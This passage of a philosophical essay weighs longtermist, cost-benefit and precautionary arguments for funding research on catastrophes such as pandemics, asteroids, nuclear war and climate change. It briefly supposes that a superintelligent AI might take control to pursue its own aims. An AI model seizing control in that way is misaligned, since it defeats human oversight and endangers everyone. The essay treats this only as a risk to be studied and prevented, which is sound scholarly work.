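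We might still be wrong about whether our efforts will make the future better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of advancing science. We may be overlooking something just as important. They reply that a decision can be reasonable given what we know now, even if later generations will know better. That seems right, but the example also suggests that finding out what we have missed could be very valuable.

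### Pandemics, AI and bednets

Greaves and MacAskill next look for actual projects that do more good than distributing bednets. Besides asteroid detection, they consider reducing the risks from pandemics and from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill rely on a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which uses three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century. The estimates range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method that gives the highest risk, which they consider flawed, and average the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1%.

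Superintelligent AI could lead to a persistent state in two ways. A system might take control to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian government might use one to make its rule permanent. Software can be copied indefinitely, so either regime could last as long as civilisation. Either might also rule over a large population, so the case for preventing such regimes does not depend entirely on whether it is bad for future people never to exist.

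Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI at 1 to 10 per cent. They take 0.1 per cent over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of these catastrophes:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

So $1 billion lowers existential risk by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion.

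| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future lives | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three projects beat bednets if there will be 10<sup>18</sup> future lives or more, but only AI safety work does if there will be 10<sup>14</sup>. Its lead is then 4,000 to 1, so the two AI estimates could together be thousands of times too optimistic before bednets matched it. But both estimates are judgements, because nobody has observed how often superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe or how many catastrophes a billion dollars prevents. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative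 evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. On their most cautious estimate of the future's size, their case for direct measures therefore depends on the example with the weakest evidence.

They also show when the AI case would fail. If there are only 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the risk is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on bednets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but grant that the issue is contentious.

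The figures are also out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, only one major foundation had AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. They describe this neglect as crucial to their argument, because the earliest funding buys the cheapest reductions in risk. A funder today would need a new estimate of what the next billion dollars would achieve.

### When no direct measure wins

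Suppose a sceptic rejects all of these estimates and thinks that no existing project against existential risk has a higher expected value than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill argue in the 2019 version of their paper that research on such projects may still be the best use of money now. The sceptic may think it highly likely that, with enough information, at least one of them would turn out to be far better than bednets, and the research could find out which.

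Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. Spending it on bednets would save 250,000 lives. The government could instead fund one of ten proposed measures against existential risk. One of them would be worth 2 million lives and the other nine are useless, but nobody knows which is which. A measure picked at random is worth 200,000 lives on average, so bednets are the better choice.

Now suppose that $10 million of research has a 1-in-10 chance of identifying the good measure. If it does, the government spends the remaining $990 million on that measure. If not, it buys bednets:

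1/10 × 1,980,000 + 9/10 × 247,500 ≈ 421,000 expected lives

The research raises the expected total by about 171,000 lives, even though it will probably fail and no measure on the list was worth funding before the research. It would be worth its cost if it had more than about a 1-in-700 chance of finding the right measure and getting the government to fund it.

This is longtermists' most direct argument for giving priority to research, and it shifts the burden of proof to critics. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a critic who rejects it on the grounds that we can't affect the far future has to hold that every option we have now makes a negligible difference. The critic must also be nearly certain that no better option will ever appear and that research could not discover one, and few people could honestly claim to be that certain.

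But the argument assumes that a much better measure probably exists and that somebody will act on the results. My ten-item list stipulated the first assumption, but a real funder would have to judge it. Each failed search should make the funder less confident in it, because otherwise "more research might find something" would justify endless spending. Greaves and MacAskill make the second assumption explicit. Because of it, the argument does not support a study of ancient mass extinctions that would change nobody's plans, even though the study is about catastrophe.

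Research might also find something better than bednets for people alive today, such as a cheaper vaccine, so longtermists need a reason to put the search for longtermist measures first. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a more speculative near-term project might beat bednets, but note that Open Philanthropy has tried hard to find one and has struggled. A longtermist can add that near-term research can help at most the billions of people who will live in the next century, whereas even on the restricted estimate the future contains 10<sup>14</sup> people.

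Instead of spending money on research now, a society could also pursue longtermist aims by investing it in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity to help the far future arises. Greaves and MacAskill treat both options as strengthening their case, without saying which is better. A longtermist who expected high investment returns and slow progress in research might reasonably choose the fund.

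### From budgets to careers and duties

Greaves and MacAskill believe the argument applies to individuals in much the same way. If $1 billion lowers a risk by 1 in 120,000, a $10,000 donation lowers it by roughly 1 in 12 billion. The near-term good the donor could do shrinks in the same proportion, so the comparison is unchanged. Greaves and MacAskill think the first dollars probably do the most good, though small donations could be relatively ineffective if projects worked only on a large scale.

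They extend this to careers with the example of Adam, a graduate who can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. They say that a donor's reasons to prefer AI safety seem to be reasons for Adam to choose it too. But a dollar has the same effect whoever gives it, while a person's work depends on talent and interest. If Adam would be a tenth as good at AI research as at economics, a 4,000-fold difference in the value of the work would still make AI the better choice. If he would contribute nothing to AI research, or hinder it, the greater value of the work would give him no reason to choose it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason to agree is that an individual's chance of making the difference is so small that some people doubt whether expected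 value is still a good guide. A later section discusses this doubt.

Whether Adam has a duty to choose AI research is a separate question, because many moral theories allow us to do less than the most good we can. Greaves and MacAskill try to show that sufficiently high stakes create a duty even on these theories. They argue that one ought to choose one of the best options available when three conditions hold:

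1. The stakes are very high.
2. The options break no serious moral rule.
3. The personal cost is comparatively small.

Greaves and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shallow pond. If a child asks you to wade in and fetch her football, you may refuse, even if her joy would outweigh the damage to your clothes. If the child is drowning, you must wade in, because the stakes are much higher and the damage to your clothes is the same. If you accept this and the figures above, reducing existential risk looks much more like saving the drowning child than fetching the football.

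Some philosophers reply that a drowning child has a great deal to lose, while a small reduction in existential risk gives each person only a tiny benefit, and that tiny benefits do not add up to a duty, however many people receive them. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier made almost no difference to any particular person's prospects, but many of us think that some people had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that the example may not settle the matter, because the Briton was not giving up a chance to save many identifiable people. A funder who chooses catastrophe research over bednets may be giving up something close to such a chance.

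The virologist who could work on either pandemic preparedness or a cosmetic treatment would have a duty to choose preparedness if the three conditions hold for her. They might not hold if the change would require a great sacrifice from her. Greaves and MacAskill say nothing new about how much morality can demand of us, but they think that society, and most individuals in rich countries, are far from the limit.

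The condition about moral rules also means this argument does not exempt catastrophe research from rules on consent or safety. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view would have justified the guillotine if the French Revolution did enough long-term good. They say no, because rules against such acts are close to absolute and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good.

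### How much priority follows

If the main estimate is right, a dollar spent on AI safety does about 40 trillion times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets. On the restricted estimate, it does 4,000 times as much. Both estimates give AI safety immense priority over bednets, but the difference is one of degree.

In its strong form, this priority outweighs other aims. Greaves and MacAskill hold that in the most important decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. A funder could then choose mainly by long-term effects and use near-term benefits mainly to break ties. They think the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that near-term benefits are small in themselves. They name three weak points in their case: the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of the far future, and the reliance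 on tiny probabilities.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may call for less change than such large multiples suggest. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume its premises and ask how much follows. The argument covers a few risks, mostly from new technology, and a few kinds of decision, such as how philanthropists spend unrestricted money and how talented people choose careers. It also applies only to the next units of spending. Once the world was spending perhaps 2 per cent of its income on well-chosen projects, further spending might do no more good than the best near-term alternatives. Most researchers in other fields could then carry on as before, but a government free to move money between fields would still have to justify giving so little to preventing extinction.

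## The case from the lives of people now alive

A government can have good reason to fund research on catastrophe without caring about the distant future. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people who are alive today, and governments already pay for safer roads and cleaner air to protect them. Some economists and philosophers argue that governments would spend far more on preventing catastrophes if they judged that spending by the standards they apply to road safety. Those ordinary standards would then justify the research without giving it special moral priority.

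### The value of a statistical life

To compare a safety measure's benefits with its cost, analysts need a dollar value for the deaths it prevents. They start from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Nobody would agree to be killed for that sum, and it does not measure what any particular person is worth.

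Economists estimate the value of preventing a death from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs and the money people spend on smoke alarms. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million per death prevented, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, applied this method to the largest disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He concentrated on asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth. According to The Harvard Crimson, he took his value of $7 million per life from a survey of the evidence by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. In a talk that the magazine Reason covered, Posner put a price on a terrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans:

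100 million × $7 million + $300 trillion for pain and suffering = $1 quadrillion

At the time, the US government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's figures, that research was worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by at least 1 in 500,000.

By the same method, a defence that works may not be worth its cost. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) compares ways to protect people from tsunamis. Sirens and better emergency services would probably cost less than the average yearly losses they prevent. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth, because the yearly cost has to be compared with the losses expected in a year, not with the full toll of a disaster that may be centuries away.

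Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, agrees with Posner that all four risks deserve more effort, but thinks he reaches that conclusion through separate arguments for each risk and applies his general method thinly and unevenly. The method is hard to apply. For an accelerator accident, for example, one team of physicists gave upper limits on the yearly probability from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. With 6 billion people alive, the first limit implies at most 120,000 expected deaths a year, and the second at most about one a century.

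### A programme for one decade

Shulman and Thornley give a more careful version of the argument. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. If these estimates are right (their reliability is discussed in a later section), the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, which is, by Shulman and Thornley's estimate, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

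They then propose a programme that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction in four steps:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of the catastrophe by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
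2. There are 330 million Americans, so the programme saves 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. US agencies discount benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley use 7 per cent a year, the highest official rate they cite, and assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years. That leaves $1.27 trillion / 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion.

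So the programme is worth at least $646 billion and costs at most $400 billion. About 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the programme's benefits would still exceed its cost even if we ignored foreigners and anyone born later.

Most of these inputs are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They defend it by asking us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This seems modest, since it means removing about a twentieth of the risk they started with, but nobody can check it and the result depends on it. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit in step 4 would fall to $323 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit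 test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Another way to value the programme is by years of healthy life, as health economists do. At $100,000 per year, it is worth about $412 billion, barely enough to justify its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers often cite but Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, it would be worth half as much. They believe many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

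Their argument about pandemics does not require forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Reducing that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the programme's pandemic measures would cost. This is probably the most secure part of their case. But Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count, too few for a global catastrophe on any of the main thresholds. Much of the justification for funding research on the very worst pandemics may therefore be its use against lesser ones.

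### How much of the programme is research

The estimate of $400 billion leaves some room above the costs that Shulman and Thornley list, which come to $319.6 billion:

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Research? |
|---|---|---|
| Biodefence, from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion | Partly, for instance prototype vaccines and better protective equipment |
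| Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion | Detection, like an asteroid survey, though most of the money is for running it |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | No |
| Reducing nuclear risk | Up to $10 billion | Mostly not, for instance treaties and taking missiles off high alert |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion | Mostly |

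Shulman and Thornley estimate the 0.1-point reduction in risk for the whole list, not for each part, so their calculation can't show that the research would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. But we can use it to work out how much each part would have to reduce the risk. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000.

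A programme can pass this test without being the best use of money. If the programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points, it saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. Both figures are excellent by the standards of US safety regulation, but well above the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets. A government that spends money only on its own citizens has a strong reason to fund the programme, but a foundation that can help anyone alive today would do better to fund bednets, unless some part of the programme is much more cost-effective than the whole.

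### Jones on AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only the risk from AI and reaches much larger sums. Covid-19 had a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP by cutting back their economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI in the next decade is at least that high, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that the analogy has many limits and does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. One difference is that people knew staying apart would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

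The values that agencies use point the same way. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. To work out how much of that to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

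*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He puts the risk at 1 per cent. The value of life, $10 million, equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 0.018, so the person should spend nearly 2 per cent of income.

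In Jones's full model, the risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. If future generations are given no weight, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent.

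Because these inputs are all uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the risk. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified in 65.1 per cent of the runs, and the average amount justified was 8.1 per cent. In 33.1 per cent of the runs, the right amount was zero. The shares of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose and on his giving every value within a range the same weight, so they are not the probability that a government should spend the money.

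The optimal budget falls between zero and 1 per cent of GDP in fewer than 2 per cent of the model's runs, because the result depends mainly on whether the first dollar buys enough safety to be worth spending. If spending a full year's GDP would remove 20 per cent of the removable risk, Jones calculates that the government should spend 7.2 per cent of GDP a year. If it would remove only 10 per cent, his condition for spending nothing holds. Nobody has measured this percentage, yet halving it changes the optimal budget from about $2 trillion a year to zero. This gives research a claim of its own, since finding out which case is true would be extremely valuable even if the spending turned out to be useless.

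Jones does not ask how a field of research could use so much money. One per cent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, and at that rate the government would spend Shulman and Thornley's ten-year budget for AI safety in about two weeks. He also assumes that people will develop AI. In an earlier paper on whether AI's benefits justify the risk, he found that people should accept fairly large risks of extinction if AI would also help them live longer. Counting only people now alive can therefore favour both heavy spending on safety and developing AI.

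### What a democracy could accept

Shulman and Thornley think governments should rely on this case because the longtermist one demands too much of people now alive. A government that followed the longtermist argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It might build colonies deep underground, where residents would live permanently apart from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. It would probably have to raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts to pay for this.

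Most voters would stop supporting such a government. Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it and keep it in place. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens are willing to pay, so the policies it supports rarely require much more of them than their own interests justify. US agencies have also had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. One reason governments may still neglect catastrophes is that anyone who campaigns for prevention bears a large part of the burden and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

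Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for this policy, because the measures that most reduce existential risk also save the most lives now, and each further measure achieves less. They illustrate these diminishing returns with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a pathogen observatory would halve the second. Whichever measure came first would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other would then reduce it by only 0.25.

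The two policies would still fund somewhat different research. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent. Work on nuclear war therefore ranks higher for someone who counts present lives than for a longtermist, while refuges for a few survivors rank much lower, since they would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. If each American would give $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

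None of this shows that longtermism is false. A private foundation doesn't need majority support, and voters may owe a sacrifice even if they would reject it. Future people cannot vote, and neither can the foreigners whom an American pandemic programme would protect. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people who fear longtermists would go too far may shut them out of politics altogether. The second point gives longtermists a good reason to compromise, but the reason is tactical.

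### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysts usually assess projects one at a time and approve each one whose benefits exceed its costs. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this rule fails for projects large enough to change how rich a whole society is.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at the later date. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare in a standard way, on which losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are:

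welfare = −(1 / consumption now + 1 / consumption later)

Consumption starts at 1. If people do nothing, it falls to a quarter, and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. People would give up as much as 40 per cent of consumption to prevent one of the catastrophes, so preventing either one for 35 per cent looks worthwhile. Preventing one raises welfare to −4.62, but preventing both raises it only to −4.73. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so the second payment hurts more, and they would give up only 33 per cent to prevent the other catastrophe.

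A summary from the American Economic Association applies this to asteroids. Once a society has dealt with climate change, a defence against asteroids is worth less to it, even though the asteroids and the technology haven't changed.

The largest catastrophe should not always take priority, even when preventing it would by itself be worth the cost. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If people could prevent only one, they should choose the largest, but the best plan overall is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the largest.

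They also apply the method to seven real dangers, using figures they describe as very rough. Preventing each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With a stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

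This is a much bigger problem for Jones than for Shulman and Thornley. The usual rule works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's $40 billion a year is about 0.14 per cent of US GDP, but Jones's 15.8 per cent of GDP for AI is not small. Jones's model accounts for each further dollar of spending hurting more, but it contains only one danger. An economist who ran it separately for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could not simply add up the three budgets.

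Martin and Pindyck's method also covers projects that make good events more likely, and one of their examples is blue-sky research. The same calculation therefore applies to curiosity-driven science and catastrophe prevention, and it gives neither special priority.

### From small risks to mass death

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and it can't be scaled up without limit. Posner's $1 quadrillion is about 36 times what the US economy now produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The figure makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in probability, as Shulman and Thornley do. For each American, the change is only about 1 in 1,800. Their programme would cost about $1,200 per person and give each person a benefit worth about $2,000 after discounting. People do spend sums like these on their own safety.

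But the deaths would happen together. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job expects that, if they die, their family and friends will live on in a working society. In a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, many of those family and friends would die too, and the survivors might have no hospitals, harvests or government. Wages don't measure how much people would pay to avoid that. Rules of thumb for converting deaths into lost consumption also fail at this scale. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing five times that share of consumption. Taken literally, this makes the death of a fifth of humanity as bad as losing all consumption, so a higher death toll could not count as worse.

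These doubts mostly suggest that the standard values are too low. Posner's allowance for pain and suffering raises his total by about 43 per cent. Shulman and Thornley note that US and British officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered plagues. Adjustments of this size would help the programme pass a government's test, but they would not make it competitive with bednets. To prefer the programme on these grounds alone, a foundation would have to count a death in a catastrophe as 20 times as bad as a death from malaria, or 4 times as bad if the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 points.

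## The case from duties of precaution and responsibility

Longtermists and cost-benefit analysts both multiply a harm by its probability, so they can give research on catastrophe more priority than other research, but not a different kind of priority. Other philosophers think that some dangers create duties that do not depend on this multiplication. If they are right, research on catastrophe might have special priority. But a duty to prevent a catastrophe might require people to cut emissions or forgo a dangerous experiment rather than do research.

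### Shue's three conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, argues that we must act against some dangers even though nobody can calculate how likely they are. He restates his conditions in a later essay, *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue, 2015):

1. The possible losses are massive.
2. Their likelihood passes a threshold. Scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the losses, and they can see the conditions for it building up.
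3. Prevention does not cost too much.

When all three conditions hold, we must act promptly and vigorously. The second condition excludes merely imagined disasters. For example, everyone would die if all the oxygen on Earth burst into flame, but nobody knows of a mechanism that could make this happen.

Shue warns against assuming that an unknown probability must be a small one. Because the losses would be so terrible, he thinks the only acceptable probability is "as close as possible to zero". He thinks we should keep lowering the risk until further reductions cost too much or we find compelling evidence that the danger was unlikely all along.

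This differs from expected value. Suppose two dangers would each kill a billion people, one with a probability of 1 in 100 and the other with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Eliminating the first saves 10 million expected lives and eliminating the second saves 100,000. If both pass Shue's threshold, he would have us push both as close to zero as we can afford, without ranking them by probability. A funder who can afford to tackle only one gets no help from this rule. (Where to set the threshold is a question for a later section.)

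The third condition also limits how much priority Shue's argument gives to preventing catastrophes, because he judges whether a cost is excessive by comparing it with the possible loss and with other demands on the money. If fighting climate change used up funds needed to prevent millions of deaths from starvation, we should not spend them on climate change, though he thinks the two need not compete. So his argument could put catastrophe prevention ahead of developing a better paint without any estimate of expected lives saved, but it would not clearly put catastrophe prevention ahead of providing bednets.

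### Acting before the research is finished

Shue thinks that once his conditions hold, it is irresponsible to call for more research instead of acting. Scientists know several ways in which ice sheets could start to collapse, but not which combinations of air temperature, water temperature and wind would trigger a collapse. Shue argues that we don't need to know. On the available evidence, all these processes need a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide, so we can prevent them by stopping the rise. In the same way, someone who shuts off the air to a furnace doesn't need to know which spark might have lit it.

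Yet this duty depends on earlier research. Without physics and decades of measurements, nobody could have said that the mechanism was understood or that the conditions were building up. Taken alone, Shue's conditions would let a society escape the duty by never looking for dangers. He partly addresses this problem by blaming leaders who remained ignorant of climate change after about 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment. Leaders are supposed to know the main threats to their societies. This supports a duty to find out, but only for people in charge, and a mathematician could reasonably say that it doesn't apply to her.

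Shue also points out that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come decades or centuries before the disaster. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could melt West Antarctica's ice. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider a collapse likely this century. Shue takes research published in 2014 to show that the collapse had already become irreversible, although most of it would happen over the next 200 to 300 years. Scientists still dispute whether the collapse is unavoidable, but Shue's point requires only that it might be. Because we may not notice the last chance when it comes, we have reason to act early and to pay for monitoring.

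A generation that has the last chance to prevent a catastrophe may have to do more than its fair share because earlier generations did too little. Shue, drawing on the philosopher Anja Karnein, says that such a generation can justly complain about its parents, but that their failure does not excuse it from protecting its descendants.

### Gardiner's rule for choosing without probabilities

Stephen Gardiner, in his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*, starts from maximin, the worst-case rule that Bostrom rejects. Gardiner doesn't accept it as a general rule either. He limits it to conditions that John Rawls had set out in *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it:

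- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. Suppose a society can pay 2 per cent of its income to prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost it everything. If the payment is sure to work, paying has the higher expected value whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50. Under Gardiner's rule, a society that can't estimate the chance should pay, because it can live with losing 2 per cent but not everything. If it learns that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the rule no longer applies because the first condition isn't met.

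These limits answer Bostrom's complaint that maximin implies we should all start partying. If every choice might end in extinction, no choice guarantees an acceptable minimum, and Gardiner's rule does not apply. But no programme can eliminate existential risk, so the rule, read strictly, would almost never apply to it. Shue's version requires only that we lower the risk as far as we reasonably can.

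Rawls's choosers are also protecting themselves, whereas in climate policy present people would pay and future people would suffer the catastrophe. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, describe how Shue later adapted Rawls's conditions to this case, arguing that gambling with other people's future to avoid an acceptable cost exploits them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a more basic objection to Gardiner, arguing that no single rule captures our intuitions about precaution. It proposes using a handful of different practices from navigation instead.

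### An asteroid and an ice sheet

The asteroid search looks very different under these conditions than under expected value. The table compares the asteroid threat as a funder would have seen it in the early 1990s, before the surveys, with the possible melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

| Condition | Asteroids 1–10 km wide, early 1990s | Greenland ice sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Massive loss (Shue) | Yes, about 1.9 billion deaths on Newberry's figures | Yes, enough water to raise the sea by 7 metres |
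| Understood mechanism (Shue) | Yes | Yes, though not the exact trigger |
| Conditions building up (Shue) | No, impacts are about as frequent as they ever were | Yes, carbon dioxide is rising |
| Bearable cost (Shue) | Yes, at most about $600 million for the search | Shue says yes, Steigleder and colleagues doubt it |
| No reliable probability (Gardiner) | No, the record of impacts gives about 1 in 5,000 per century | Yes |
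| Acceptable worst case if we are cautious (Gardiner) | No, a search cannot guarantee that we survive an impact | Disputed |

Asteroids are a good example for expected value but a poor one for precaution, because Shue and Gardiner designed their rules for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate. The search for asteroids might still have been a duty on other grounds, since Shue offers his conditions as sufficient for a duty, not as necessary.

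Climate change fits Shue's conditions much better, but the duty there is mainly to stop burning fossil fuels. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, that case would also fit better, and the duty would be to deflect it. The conditions therefore apply most clearly when scientists already know enough to act and least clearly when a danger still needs to be found, which makes them an awkward basis for giving research special priority.

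### What scientists owe for the risks they create

A person who creates a danger usually has duties that a bystander lacks. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, applies this to research. She distinguishes scientists' role responsibilities, such as reporting data honestly and reviewing colleagues' work, from the general responsibilities that everyone has. The general ones include avoiding recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (creating one without noticing when one should have noticed). A landowner who burns off brush in a dry summer is negligent if she doesn't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if she sees the danger and lights it anyway.

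Some scientists have claimed that their role frees them from such worries. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientists can accept no handicaps in pursuing knowledge. Douglas replies that we don't value knowledge above everything, because we would not hand over our children for chemical testing even if it were the best way to learn how the chemicals work. She grants that some roles reduce a person's general duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system assigns the job of uncovering them to someone else. Science has no such arrangement. If outsiders were to take over scientists' general duties, they would have to follow every project at every stage, with the power to change it, and scientists would lose their independence.

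This does give scientists a duty to do some research on catastrophe. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Douglas, he found that this was impossible, though Baum and Barrett say only "very unlikely". Probably nobody outside the project would have thought of the danger, let alone been able to check it. If the physicists had gone ahead without checking, they would have been taking a risk with everyone's life.

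But this duty only requires researchers to study the risks of their own work before they go ahead, and the bomb's designers could have met it just as well by not testing the bomb. It doesn't require anyone to search for asteroids, because researchers didn't create that risk. Nor does it require the virologist choosing between pandemic preparedness and a cosmetic treatment to choose preparedness, unless her own work has made a pandemic more likely.

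Douglas also argues that this is the same duty of care that drivers have, and that scientists have more to be careful about because they can do more harm. The duty therefore gives research on catastrophe a moral claim that a budget-maker might miss when ranking projects, but the claim comes from ordinary rules about endangering other people.

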